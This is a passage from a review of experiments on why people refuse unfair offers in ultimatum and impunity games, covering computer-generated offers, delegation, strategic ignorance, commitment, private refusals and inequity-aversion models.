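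But the three-person experiment is weak evidence for this explanation. When the responder and the third player would each get less than 15% of the money, the typical responder accepted none of the human offers and only 2% of the computer's. Refusing the computer's offer destroyed both players' small shares without punishing anyone responsible or making the two more equal.

These refusals also cost responders very little. Each responder answered 324 offers, and only four of them, drawn at random, counted for payment, so a share of 2 euros was worth about 2.5 cents on average when the responder decided. With so little at stake, and with human and computer offers mixed together, a responder could easily apply one rule to every offer. The screen also listed what "the computer gets", which may have encouraged people to treat the computer as another player.

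The difference was larger for offers that gave the responder a fair share but not the third player. The median responder accepted 52% of these offers when they came from a human and 67% when they came from a computer. About a quarter of a second after a human offer appeared, electrical activity recorded from the responder's scalp varied with how fairly the offer treated the two recipients, but after a computer offer it did not. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that a proposer's intentions affect how the responder first evaluates an offer, but do not necessarily determine whether the responder accepts it.

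Two other experiments show that people will refuse offers even at the expense of someone who did nothing wrong. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite work by Civai and others in which a random number generator divided money between two people. Participants still refused unequal divisions, including when they were deciding for somebody else, which is evidence that people care about outcomes. Falk and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and Wolfe in which responders refused offers even when this helped or harmed a bystander. This result counts against simple inequity aversion, because the responders did not mind leaving the bystander better or worse off than the players.

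### Did participants believe the cover story?

In both the Sanfey and Zhou studies, the researchers deceived participants by presenting offers from a preset schedule as offers from people. A participant who guessed this would have had no more reason to be angry at a supposed person than at a computer, so suspicion should have reduced the difference in refusals between the two kinds of offers.

Sanfey defends the deception with the same reasoning, and adds that no participant mentioned suspicion afterwards. The refusal rates for human offers were also almost the same as in unpublished data from ordinary single games. Disbelief is therefore unlikely to have distorted the rates for human offers much.

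Participants who believe everything they are told can still guess what the experiment is about. In both experiments, the same people answered human and computer offers in a mixed order, with a label before each one. This makes the contrast obvious and may encourage people to treat computers more leniently than they would if they never saw a human offer. The dice experiment avoids this problem because each participant played only one version. It also used real players and a visible roll, and the other person still stood to lose. It is therefore the best evidence that intention itself matters, although it was not an ultimatum game and only 23 people responded to the dice.

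The visible roll may also explain why the dice made so much more difference than the computer that chose for the proposer. Nobody watching the dice could blame A for the result, but a computer choosing out of sight leaves more room for doubt. With the computer, a responder who is not paying close attention may see only a person about to receive 8 coins.

### Refusals with nobody to blame

The experiments suggest that blame accounts for a large part of refusal but not all of it. Taking away the fair alternative cut refusals of 8/2 offers by about half, and replacing a person's decision with dice cut the average sanction by more than four fifths. Yet people also refused unequal offers that involved no human choice, including 22% of 8/2 offers from proposers who had no alternative and 34% of Zhou and colleagues' unfair computer offers. In the three-person game, the typical responder refused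 most of the computer's offers that gave them less than 15% of the money. Models based only on outcomes or only on intentions fail. Falk and colleagues find that a model combining the two fits their results best.

Responders may also be judging the proposer's character. In some models that Falk and colleagues discuss, people differ in how kind they are, and their choices are evidence of this. A proposer who passes up an equal split looks greedier than one who had no choice, and a roll of the dice provides no evidence about character. These models also predict that people will punish a deliberate choice more than a random one, so the experiments cannot easily separate anger at an action from dislike of the person who chose it.

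This pattern fits fairly well with the idea that refusing unfair offers protects people from exploitation. People who expect refusals may make better offers, but dice do not respond to incentives, so refusing bad rolls would only lose money. If refusal is protective, people should be most inclined to refuse when another person made the offer and could have made a better one. The remaining refusals of offers from dice and computers bring no such benefit, and could come from a separate dislike of inequality or from a rough rule that people apply more widely than is useful.

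None of these experiments closely matches the case of software that bargains for someone. In the experiments by Sanfey and by Zhou and colleagues, no person would collect the computer's share of the money. The dice did act for a person, player A, but player A had no say in using them. Someone who sends a program to bargain has chosen to do so and may have chosen its instructions, so a responder could reasonably blame that person for the program's low offer.

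## Do people refuse a proposer who is committed and cannot back down?

In the standard ultimatum game, the offer is final when the responder sees it. A proposer who has offered 2 euros out of 10 cannot raise the offer to 3. Every refusal is therefore a refusal of a committed demand, and the responder cannot be haggling for more.

The rules of the ultimatum game require every proposer to make a single final offer, so the responder can't blame the proposer for making it final. Outside the laboratory, people often choose to be bound. They rule out concessions in advance, send a delegate with fixed instructions, or avoid finding out what the other side would get. A responder might resent that choice as well as the low offer and refuse more often, or might see that the proposer can no longer raise the offer and give in, as Schelling's argument about commitment requires.

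### Sending a delegate

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, had a third person, the delegate, make the offer on the proposer's behalf. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, describes how this worked. The proposer set the delegate's pay for each amount the delegate might secure for the proposer, and could not change it later. This pay came from a separate budget, so hiring a delegate cost the proposer nothing. If the responder refused, the delegate also got nothing.

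Proposers with delegates got a larger share, even though in theory delegating gains them nothing, because they can already make a final offer themselves. When delegation was optional, 75% of proposers chose it. After further experiments, Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that responders were less willing to refuse a low offer because refusing would also cost the delegate their pay. Proposers took advantage of this by having their delegates offer less.

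Another possibility is that responders are unsure whom to blame. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, let proposers falsely claim that a delegate had made the decision. Offers were either 80 or 30 units out of 200, and every offer of 30 came with the message that the proposer had delegated. Responders accepted these low offers more readily in a setting that allowed the lie, and most readily when delegates could refuse to act as scapegoats. A refusal also cancelled the delegate's pay, so responders may have accepted because they were unsure whom to blame or because they didn't want to hurt the delegate.

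An agent with no stake in the outcome seems to make little difference to the offers responders will accept. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) reports an online experiment with four versions. The agent had to pass on the proposer's offer in one version and could ignore it in another, while in the other two the proposer set an upper or lower limit. Responders knew which version they were in, but their minimal acceptable offers did not differ significantly between versions. If they had objected to a proposer who bound the agent, they should have asked for more when the agent had to pass on the offer. With about 40 people in each condition, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

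The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Schotter and others in which binding an agent did lead to more failed negotiations. When the two sides bargained face to face, 6% of negotiations failed. When the proposer instead gave an agent one set of instructions beforehand, about 15% failed, mainly because of the limits the proposer had set. The two sides had private information about value and cost, so an agent's limit could rule out a deal that both principals would have accepted. The failures therefore aren't necessarily refusals of a committed demand.

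### Choosing not to know

Schelling also argued that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer. Someone who doesn't know what the other side would find reasonable can't be expected to offer it, so the better-informed person has to give way. For example, you step aside when a distracted pedestrian is about to walk into you.

*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) tested this with 592 participants in Cologne. The proposer offered option A or option B, and a refusal left both players with nothing. Option A always paid the proposer more than option B did. In half the games, chosen at random, option A gave the proposer 6 euros and the responder 1, while option B gave them nearly equal amounts. In the other half, option A paid both players more than option B did. Responders always knew which case applied. The table shows how many accepted the 6/1 split, depending on what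 the proposer knew and why.

| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted 6/1 |
|---|---|
| The rules informed the proposer | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The rules kept the proposer ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The proposer chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| The proposer chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| The proposer was ignorant, perhaps by choice | 21 of 31 (68%) |

Responders accepted almost every bad offer when the rules kept the proposer ignorant, but 5 of the 12 refused when the proposer had chosen to stay ignorant. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that people object to a bargainer who arranges an excuse, though the groups were very small.

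Even proposers who chose to stay ignorant may have benefited somewhat. Acceptance was 18 percentage points higher than when the proposer had chosen to find out, although with so few people the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). Conrads and Irlenbusch also asked the 35 responders whose proposers had found out whether they would have accepted if the proposer had stayed ignorant. Twenty-one said yes, significantly more than the 14 who had actually accepted, though hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than paid decisions.

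In the last row of the table, proposers who tried to find out succeeded only half the time, so a proposer who remained ignorant might have tried. Responders were more lenient with these proposers than with those who had certainly chosen ignorance, though again the difference was not significant.

Responders were harshest towards proposers who chose to find out what the responder would get and then offered the 6/1 split anyway. They accepted that split less often from these proposers than from those whom the rules had informed. Both groups knew the same thing and offered the same money, so the difference must come from how they came to know it. Of the 35 proposers who looked and found that A was bad for the responder, only 3 offered it.

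### When blindness helps and when it hurts

In Poulsen's experiment, player A demanded part of 100 points, then player B made a demand. If the two demands came to 100 or less, each player got what they had asked for, and otherwise both got nothing. If B saw that A had demanded 80, B was in much the same position as a responder offered 20. But B could commit in advance to not seeing A's demand, and A would know if B had done so. A then had no reason to expect B to settle for what was left.

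The 72 participants played 15 rounds. At first more than 60% of the B players chose to see the demand, but by the end fewer than 15% did. Poulsen suggests that people start by assuming information is useful and need time to unlearn this. When B chose not to look, A demanded exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases and more than 50 in 5. B earned about 46 points on average after choosing not to look, compared with 31 after choosing to look.

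First movers almost never punished B for shutting out their demand, but they had little to resent because B was using the commitment to get an equal split. In Conrads and Irlenbusch's experiment, ignorance led to a 6/1 split, and responders often refused it.

Commitment worked for the B players only because the A players could see it. In another version, A did not learn whether B had chosen to look. A players then demanded about 60 on average, and B players who hadn't looked demanded about 49. Their demands often clashed, and these pairs earned only 45% of the available money. Commitment races also carry the risk that both sides lose money because their demands clash.

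Blindness has the opposite effect in the yes-no game, a variant of the ultimatum game in which the responder accepts or refuses without seeing the offer. Poulsen's blind player still names a demand, which the other player must leave room for. The blind responder in the yes-no game gives one answer whatever the offer is, so they cannot refuse 2 euros while accepting 5. A proposer who expects a yes therefore has no financial reason to offer more than the minimum. *Trust in generosity* (2014) explains that the yes-no game, unlike the ultimatum game, has essentially one equilibrium, in which the proposer offers as little as possible and the responder accepts.

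Güth, Levati and colleagues (2005), in *Buying a pig in a poke*, found that responders accepted offers without seeing them, even though proposers were greedier than in ordinary ultimatum games and responders expected them to be. Expecting a poor offer is evidently not enough to make most people refuse. Responders who refuse blind cannot single out greedy proposers and might punish a generous one.

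### Locking in a demand

*On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016) comes closest to testing a proposer who chooses to be bound. Pairs of students played department heads dividing a salary budget. Whoever did better in a quiz had a stronger claim, because the imaginary company had previously given 75% to the better performer. In the basic version, the pair exchanged offers and messages for up to ten minutes. In a second version, the better performer could stop the discussion at any point and make a final offer that they could not take back.

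Only 3 of the 29 better performers used this option. They demanded 63%, 70% and 74% of the money, and all three partners accepted. Just having the option raised the better performers' average share from 55% to 60%. Their partners gave way sooner, even though the better performers did not open with higher demands. When partners replied to an opening offer, they proposed to give the better performer 54% on average, compared with 45% in the basic version.

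Three cases are too few to show that people give in to chosen commitments, and the setting made refusal unlikely. The better performers had earned their position, and 19 of the 29 partners considered the final-offer option perfectly fair. In a third version, an ordinary ultimatum game with the same quiz and history, responders refused only 2 of 28 offers, although proposers asked for 65% on average. The quiz and the company's history probably explain much of why so few refused.

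Chlaß and Miettinen let proposers commit in a game for 12 euros. In this version, both players made any commitments at the same time, before the proposer made an offer. A proposer who cares only about money has no reason to commit. Suppose the responder commits to getting at least 7 euros. A proposer who has not committed can offer 7 and keep 5, while one who has committed to getting at least 6 gets only 2 euros, the proposer's payment when there is no deal.

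Proposers committed anyway, but rarely to greedy demands. By the last rounds, nearly all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair reached a deal. The experiment therefore has few cases of a responder facing a proposer committed to an unfair demand.

There is also some evidence on whether people lower their own demands when they know the other side is bound. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, responders could announce a minimum before the proposer made an offer. Chlaß and Miettinen report that proposers in that experiment could commit too, and that some responders learned of the proposer's commitment before choosing their own. Knowing this did not change what they did. In Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, responders asked for only about 0.34 euros less, out of 12 euros, when proposers could also commit.

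Commitment may also make agreement less likely when people don't know each other's costs. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a model that predicts this for negotiations over a public good, which benefits both sides whoever pays for it. The effect was no longer significant once they allowed for motives other than money.

### When the responder commits first

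When the responder announces a binding minimum before the offer, the proposer faces a final demand. Chlaß and Miettinen's responders were more restrained in making these demands than proposers are in the ordinary game. None of them demanded 10 euros, the best demand in theory, while seven proposers in the ordinary game tried a total of 39 times to keep 10 or more. About a fifth of the responders' commitments were for more than half the money, and proposers only gradually learned to concede to them.

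By the last round, committed responders earned about 2.30 euros more than responders in the ordinary game, while proposers' earnings did not differ significantly. Most of the gain therefore came from deals that would otherwise have failed. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, responders gained at the proposers' expense. When responders had delegates whose pay scale the proposer could see, the responders' share rose from 39.2% to 48.8%, and the proposers' share fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. Refusals still destroyed about 12% of the money. When proposers could not see the pay scale, delegation reduced the responders' share, because proposers expected the delegates to accept lower offers.

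Some proposers prefer not to know the responder's minimum. In an experiment by Poulsen and Tan, the responder set a binding minimum and the proposer could look at it for free. A third of proposers did not look, and offered half. Conrads and Irlenbusch say that the proposers who looked offered exactly the minimum, but Poulsen says that many of them would not give most of the money to responders who had demanded it. If Poulsen is right, proposers, like responders, give up money to refuse lopsided final demands.

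Responders often set a minimum offer but could still gain by accepting less. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, they chose both a minimum and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. If the minimum is 5 euros and the penalty is 3, accepting an offer of 4 still leaves the responder 1 euro, which is more than refusing would, so the minimum is not fully credible. With a penalty of 5, accepting any offer below the minimum would lose money. Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when responders did so.

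### Extortion in a repeated game

People have also faced programs that follow a fixed and exploitative strategy, although in a different game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide in every round whether to cooperate. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can enforce an unequal division of the gains from cooperation. If P is what each player earns when both always defect, an extortionate strategy ensures that, on average,

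own payoff − P = χ × (partner's payoff − P)

where χ (chi) is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three cents for every cent the partner gains. The partner still earns most by cooperating fully, just as a responder earns most by accepting a low offer.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents. But people refused to cooperate fully with them, which lowered the people's own earnings and the programs' even more, so the extortionate programs earned less than the generous ones.

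Withholding cooperation from an extortionate player looks like refusing an unfair ultimatum, but the player who does it may hope to teach the other to behave better, a motive that the one-shot game excludes. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that in games between people, partners of extortionate players often defected at a cost to themselves. The extortioners, who could win a 10-euro bonus, did not become more cooperative. Without the bonus, the extortioners earned less than generous players did.

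People do not always resist extortion successfully. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where stronger players could replace their partners, extortioners earned 27.1 cents on average and other strong players earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, yet they cooperated at least as often as the partners of fairer players. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion succeeded only when it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down when players attempted extortion.

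People may even prefer to be represented by someone unyielding. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups had to reach a shared target, and members elected representatives to decide how much their group would contribute. Members tended to vote for people who looked after the group's interests, despite the risk that everyone would miss the target. Some of these representatives behaved like extortioners, contributing less and getting other groups to make up the difference.

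### Is it the commitment or the low offer?

Researchers have run real-money experiments on proposers who hire delegates, choose to stay uninformed or can declare an offer final, and on responders who commit to a minimum they will accept. None of these experiments isolates the most relevant case, in which a proposer deliberately and publicly locks in an offer of, say, 2 euros out of 10 before meeting the responder. To measure the effect of that choice, an experimenter would need to compare how often people refuse this offer with how often they refuse the same 2 euros when only the rules make it final. The experiments also didn't include proposers who handed the decision to a program that they knew would never concede.

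The existing results show that people refuse low offers, including final ones, but not that they refuse commitment as such. Responders almost never refused commitments to equal splits, and proposers with delegates did better than those without. How a proposer came to be bound or ignorant seems to matter when the offer is poor, mostly because it affects how much the responder blames them. A proposer who chooses to lock in a low offer would be easy to blame, so responders might well refuse more often than in the ordinary game, but this is still a prediction.

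## Do people refuse in private, or when refusal hurts only themselves?

When a responder refuses 2 euros out of 10, the proposer usually loses the other 8 and knows why, and the experimenter usually has a record of who refused. Any of these facts could be the reason for refusing.

According to one account, people refuse low offers to protect their reputation. Even among strangers who will never meet again, a responder may not want to look like someone who accepts anything. If that is why they refuse, refusals should disappear when nobody can learn of them. According to a rival account, people refuse low offers even in private, because the offer makes them angry or because they think accepting is wrong. In the purest form of this account, a responder would ignore immediate consequences and refuse 2 euros out of 10 even if refusing didn't hurt the proposer and nobody ever found out.

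### The same offer in three games

Experimenters can test these accounts by changing what a refusal does and who learns of it. The table shows what happens in three games when the proposer offers 2 euros out of 10.

| Game | Proposer / responder get, if the responder accepts | Proposer / responder get, if the responder refuses | Does the proposer learn of a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 8 / 2 | 0 / 0 | Yes |
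| Impunity game | 8 / 2 | 8 / 0 | Yes |
| Private impunity game | 8 / 2 | 8 / 0 | No |

People who ignore immediate consequences should refuse equally often in all three games, while people who refuse only to make the proposer lose money should refuse only in the ultimatum game. Someone who wants the proposer to know they object has a reason to refuse in the ordinary impunity game, where the proposer learns of the refusal, but not in the private version, where the proposer doesn't.

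### When the proposer does not find out

In *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002) hid individual refusals from some proposers, though refusing still punished them. In Bonn and Jerusalem, 192 people played eight rounds of an ultimatum game, each time with a new opponent. The proposer offered either 5/5 or 8/2. In half the sessions, proposers saw each answer immediately. In the other half, they learned only their total earnings at the end, so they could work out how many of their offers had been refused, but not when or by whom.

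On average, responders refused 22.5% of the 8/2 offers in sessions where proposers could not see their answers and 40.6% in sessions where they could. With only six sessions of each kind, this difference is not firmly established (one-tailed p = 0.09). It also shrank over time. With visible answers, the refusal rate fell from 39.8% in the first four rounds to 29.1% in the last four, and by the final round it was close to the rate for hidden answers.

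Abbink and colleagues infer that responders refused some early offers to teach proposers a lesson. No responder met the same proposer twice, so only other responders could benefit from the lesson, and towards the end there was nobody left to benefit. Proposers switched to an equal split after 44% of refusals, compared with 11% of acceptances, though they often switched back later. If responders had refused simply because they enjoyed letting greedy proposers know they had been caught, they would have had no reason to stop in the last rounds.

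This is evidence for a kind of reputation that responders share as a group. Some people still refused when their answers were hidden, which shows that people will punish a proposer even when the proposer won't notice at the time. These refusals don't show that people ignore consequences, because each one still took 8 points from the proposer.

### When the experimenter does not find out

Participants might also refuse unfair offers in order to impress the experimenter. This worry arose from the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes two of the experiments that prompted the worry. In one, 79% of dictators gave away some of their 10 dollars. In the other, which was set up so that even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, two thirds of dictators gave nothing. If people give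 partly to look good to the experimenter, they might refuse unfair offers for the same reason.

Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested both questions in 1995 with three groups of 20 people. In each group, ten proposers and ten responders divided 4 dollars ten times, with a new partner each time. The proposer chose between an equal split and an unequal one, which ranged from 2.20/1.80 to 3.80/0.20. One group played an ultimatum game in which the experimenter could see their choices. Another played the same game with each person's choices hidden from the experimenter. The third played an impunity game in which the experimenter could see the choices.

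Bolton and Zwick counted the games that ended as backward induction predicts, with the responder accepting an unequal offer. Over the last five rounds, this happened in 30% of the ordinary ultimatum games, 46% of those hidden from the experimenter and 100% of the impunity games, where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. The first two figures combine proposers' and responders' choices, so they are not refusal rates. But the 100% figure means that nobody refused in the 50 impunity games, even when the offer was 20 cents and the proposer kept 3.80 dollars. Responders following a policy that ignores immediate consequences would have refused at least some of these offers. Removing the power to punish also raised the percentage much more than hiding the game from the experimenter did.

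Later tests also found that it made little difference whether the experimenter could see people's choices. Bolton and colleagues found no effect in a new dictator experiment, and attribute the earlier differences to how the instructions presented the game. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, made exactly the same change in anonymity in three of the most common games used to study social preferences, and found no significant effect in any of them. So a wish to impress the experimenter probably does not explain most refusals in the ordinary ultimatum game.

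### When only the responder loses

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found far more refusals in impunity games than Bolton and Zwick had. They report in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers, such as 200 yen out of 1,000, in the impunity game. About as many refused in the private version, while 60–70% refused in the ultimatum game. In some experiments people stated in advance what they would accept, and in others they answered one unfair offer or a series.

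Yamagishi and colleagues call emotion a commitment device. In their account, anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard what a refusal will achieve at that moment, so they behave consistently. Over time, this consistency preserves their integrity and gives them a reputation for reliably refusing bad treatment.

Two other studies also found that people refuse unfair offers in the impunity game. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2009), 15 students in a brain scanner refused about 45% of unfair offers. Those who refused more often also had more activity in the right anterior insula, part of the region that responded to unfair human offers in Sanfey's experiment. Only two of the ten games counted for payment, so refusing 200 yen cost only about 40 yen on average, or roughly 40 cents. *Impunity under pressure*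 (Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2018) found that people refused more unfair offers when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that some people have an impulse to refuse and restrain it if they have time.

Even in Yamagishi's experiments, the refusal rate was nearly half lower in the impunity game, where refusing could not hurt the proposer, than in the ultimatum game. Many responders evidently took the consequences into account. A policy of refusing unfair offers regardless of the consequences could describe the third or so who refused in the impunity game, but not the additional responders who refused in the ultimatum game.

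### Alone with an envelope of cash

Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, objected that Yamagishi's responders had not been truly anonymous. In the versions on paper, an experimenter collected each responder's sealed envelope and later returned it with any money inside, so responders could suspect that the experimenter knew their answer. In the computer version, the computer recorded each responder's choices.

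Ma and colleagues ran an experiment with 427 students in Hefei, China. One at a time, students took an envelope into a cubicle. It contained the rules, the cash and an offer that the researchers had invented but presented as coming from an earlier participant. Students accepted by taking the money and refused by leaving it in the envelope, which they then sealed and dropped into a ballot box. In some sessions an experimenter stayed in the cubicle and watched. The table shows how many of the 355 students offered 2 yuan out of 10 refused. The proposer would keep 8 yuan whether they accepted or refused.

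| | Proposer would learn of the choice | Proposer would not learn of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watched | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watched | 52.6% | 31.3% |

More than half of the students refused when either the experimenter or the proposer would know, compared with fewer than a third when nobody would. Ma and colleagues conclude that concern for reputation raises the refusal rate, and that negative emotion is enough to make some people refuse even without that concern.

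The difference could have causes other than reputation. When nobody watched but the proposer would learn of the choice, the proposer would not know who had made it. Refusing could therefore do little for the student's reputation, but the student could still use it to send a stranger an angry message. The private refusals are hard to interpret too. The students also marked on a sheet how they would answer every possible offer, with no money depending on it. In the fully private condition, 35.9% said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, but 23.9% said they would refuse 8. Some may dislike inequality even when it favors them, and others may have answered carelessly. So the private refusal rate, though significantly above zero, is weak evidence that anger caused the refusals.

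The large effect of an audience may be consistent with the small effects of experimenter anonymity in other studies. An experimenter standing in the cubicle is much harder to ignore than one who could look up the answers later. Also, in an impunity game, a refusal can change only the responder's own earnings and what other people think.

### Real proposers who did not know the game

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, by Vincent Buskens and colleagues, reports few refusals in an impunity game with real proposers. The study recruited 156 students in Utrecht, half as proposers and half as responders. Each student played 48 games, randomly paired with a new partner each time, and the game switched between ultimatum and impunity every 12 rounds. Proposers offered either half or 20%. They did not know which game they were playing, so they could not offer less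 when a refusal could not hurt them. Proposers learned only their total points at the end, and refusals in the impunity game did not change that total, so those refusals were in effect private.

Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but 6.5% in the impunity game, where they could not punish the proposer by refusing. Yet they reported more anger and envy, and less happiness, about unfair offers in the impunity game. Buskens and colleagues suggest that being unable to punish the proposer frustrated them. If anger alone were enough to make people refuse, the impunity game should have produced more refusals. The researchers conclude that people refuse when it affects the proposer's payoff, and otherwise control their anger and take the money.

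The anger ratings are weaker evidence than the refusal rates. Average anger was only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, even in the impunity game, and responders gave their ratings after all 48 rounds. By then they had accepted many offers they could do nothing about, which may have affected how they remembered those offers.

On this evidence, very few people follow a policy that ignores immediate consequences. In each of the ten sessions, four responders wore sensors that recorded brain and facial muscle activity. Only eight of them refused any offers in the impunity game, but those eight refused 24 times in total.

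### Why are the private refusal rates so different?

The Utrecht students' refusal rate in the impunity game, 6.5%, is far below the 30–40% in Yamagishi's experiments. They also refused less often in the ultimatum game, but this does not account for the gap, because their impunity-game rate was only about a fifth of their ultimatum-game rate, compared with about half in Yamagishi's experiments.

Yamagishi and colleagues had attributed Bolton and Zwick's result to the wording of the instructions. Bolton and Zwick asked players to choose between boxes containing payments and didn't mention accepting or rejecting an offer. People may be more willing to give up money when the instructions call it "rejecting" something. But Buskens and colleagues used the language of accepting and rejecting, and still found few refusals.

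They also criticize the use of preset offers. Participants who doubt that the proposer is real may also doubt that their choice affects anyone's payment. This would make the two games seem more alike and could have narrowed the gap between their refusal rates in Yamagishi's experiments. It explains the high refusal rate in the impunity game less well, because people who suspect there is no proposer have nobody to be angry with.

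Expectations are a better explanation for Bolton and Zwick's result. Their proposers knew that refusals could not hurt them, and all chose the unequal split in the last five rounds. Responders may have come to expect such offers and stopped minding them. This could not have happened in Utrecht, where proposers made unfair offers a little over 40% of the time in both games. That control is the experiment's main strength, but it may also have made the offers less offensive, because a proposer who doesn't know whether a refusal would hurt them is not taking advantage of the responder's weakness.

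Repetition probably matters more. Responders in Utrecht received about ten unfair offers in each game, and someone who would give up money once to make a point may not want to do so ten times. Playing both games in turn also made it obvious that refusing punished the proposer only in the ultimatum game. Brain recordings offer some support, since unfair offers produced a stronger response than fair ones only in that game. Buskens and colleagues suggest that people in the impunity game had decided to accept before they saw the offer. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, since the students in Takagishi's scanner played ten rounds and still refused almost half of the unfair offers.

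The largest recent test, *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025), recruited 2,572 people in the United States for two online experiments. Each person played only one of the two games, once in each role, with 10 cents or 10 pence to divide. The impunity game was private. Responders stated in advance the lowest offer they would accept, which averaged 3.96 in the ultimatum game and 3.08 in the impunity game in the first experiment, and 4.04 and 3.39 in the second. About a third of responders in the impunity game demanded exactly half (32% in the first experiment and 37% in the second), although the demand could only cost them money.

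That is closer to Yamagishi's result than to the Utrecht one, but these people risked at most a few pennies. Their answers also may not have come from anger, since they set their thresholds before seeing any offer. When Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara asked other participants to do what they thought was morally right, the average threshold in the impunity game rose to 4.23, while the ultimatum threshold hardly changed, so some people may refuse in private because they think they ought to.

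In one study, most people accepted a low offer even though refusing cost them nothing. Doñate-Buendía, Bejarano and García-Gallego (2023), in *Gender Identification and Stake Size Effects in the Impunity Game*, asked nearly 600 people in Spain to imagine receiving 20% of 5 or 10 euros. A prize draw unrelated to their answers decided who got paid.

The Utrecht experiment better shows what people do when they understand the game well and face it repeatedly. Ma and colleagues' private condition is a better guide to how people respond to a single unexpected offer, although the sum was small and some of the refusals may have been careless. Probably up to a third of people will refuse a small unfair offer once when nobody can know and nobody else loses, and far fewer will keep refusing. Most people's tendency to refuse therefore gives them little protection from a proposer who can arrange to lose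 nothing when they refuse.

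## Do refusals come from spite, fairness or anger?

Responders refuse far less often when a refusal costs the proposer nothing, so evidently many of them want the proposer to lose money. They might want this out of spite, because they dislike having less than someone else, or because the proposer has made them angry. These motives are hard to separate, and the best-known formula for inequity aversion implies a form of spite.

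### Inequity aversion as a formula

In the model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, a person's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = own money − α × max(other's money − own money, 0) − β × max(own money − other's money, 0)

α (alpha) measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β (beta) how much they dislike being ahead. A person can't be both at once, so β has no effect when a responder gets less than half.

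Suppose the pie is 1 and the proposer offers a share x below one half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − x and is ahead by 1 − 2x, so the responder's utility is x − α(1 − 2x). If the responder refuses, both get nothing and the utility is zero. The responder therefore accepts when

x − α(1 − 2x) ≥ 0, which means x ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The right-hand side is the minimal acceptable offer, which is a third of the pie when α is 1. A responder with that α refuses 3 euros out of 10, because the 4-euro gap outweighs the 3 euros, but accepts 4 euros, because the gap is then only 2 euros.

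| α | Minimal acceptable offer | Most the responder would pay to take 1 euro from someone who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 33 cents |
| 1 | 33% | 50 cents |
| 2 | 40% | 67 cents |

The last column follows from the same formula. Destroying 1 euro that belongs to someone who is ahead narrows the gap by 1 euro and raises the responder's utility by α. Each euro the responder pays to do this costs 1 in money and widens the gap by 1 euro, so it lowers utility by 1 + α. The responder will therefore pay up to α / (1 + α) for every euro destroyed. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, points out that people with this utility function want to hurt those who have more than they do. Unlike someone who is spiteful towards everyone, they do not want to hurt a person who has less.

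Models that explain refusals by spite alone have to assume a great deal of it, and Rotemberg doubts that real people are so hostile. Costa-Gomes and Zauner estimated that participants in the United States would have to be willing to pay 54 cents to destroy a dollar of someone else's money. In a model by David Levine, 72% of people would pay more than 25 cents to do so, and 20% would pay more than 95 cents. Rotemberg argues that if people were like this, there would be massive amounts of vandalism.

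Experiments by Charness and Rabin suggest that most people are kinder. In one, 73% of participants gave up 100 units of money so that another person could gain 400. Almost everyone also chose 20 for themselves and 80 for the other person over nothing for both. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone with an α above one third would have chosen nothing for both.

In Rotemberg's own model, people are mildly altruistic and expect others to be the same. A low offer shows that the proposer is less altruistic than expected, so the responder gets angry and takes pleasure in harming the proposer. Someone like this could be kind to strangers and still refuse 2 euros out of 10. The idea is close to negative reciprocity, except that the responder reacts to what the offer reveals about the proposer's character.

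### Can moral concern make people refuse?

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe combine spite, meaning dislike of being behind, with a moral concern. People in their model give some weight, κ (kappa), to what they would earn if everyone acted as they do, and the rest, 1 − κ, to what they actually earn. The researchers prove that, if κ is below 1, a responder in this model will refuse some positive offers if and only if α, the strength of spite, is above zero.

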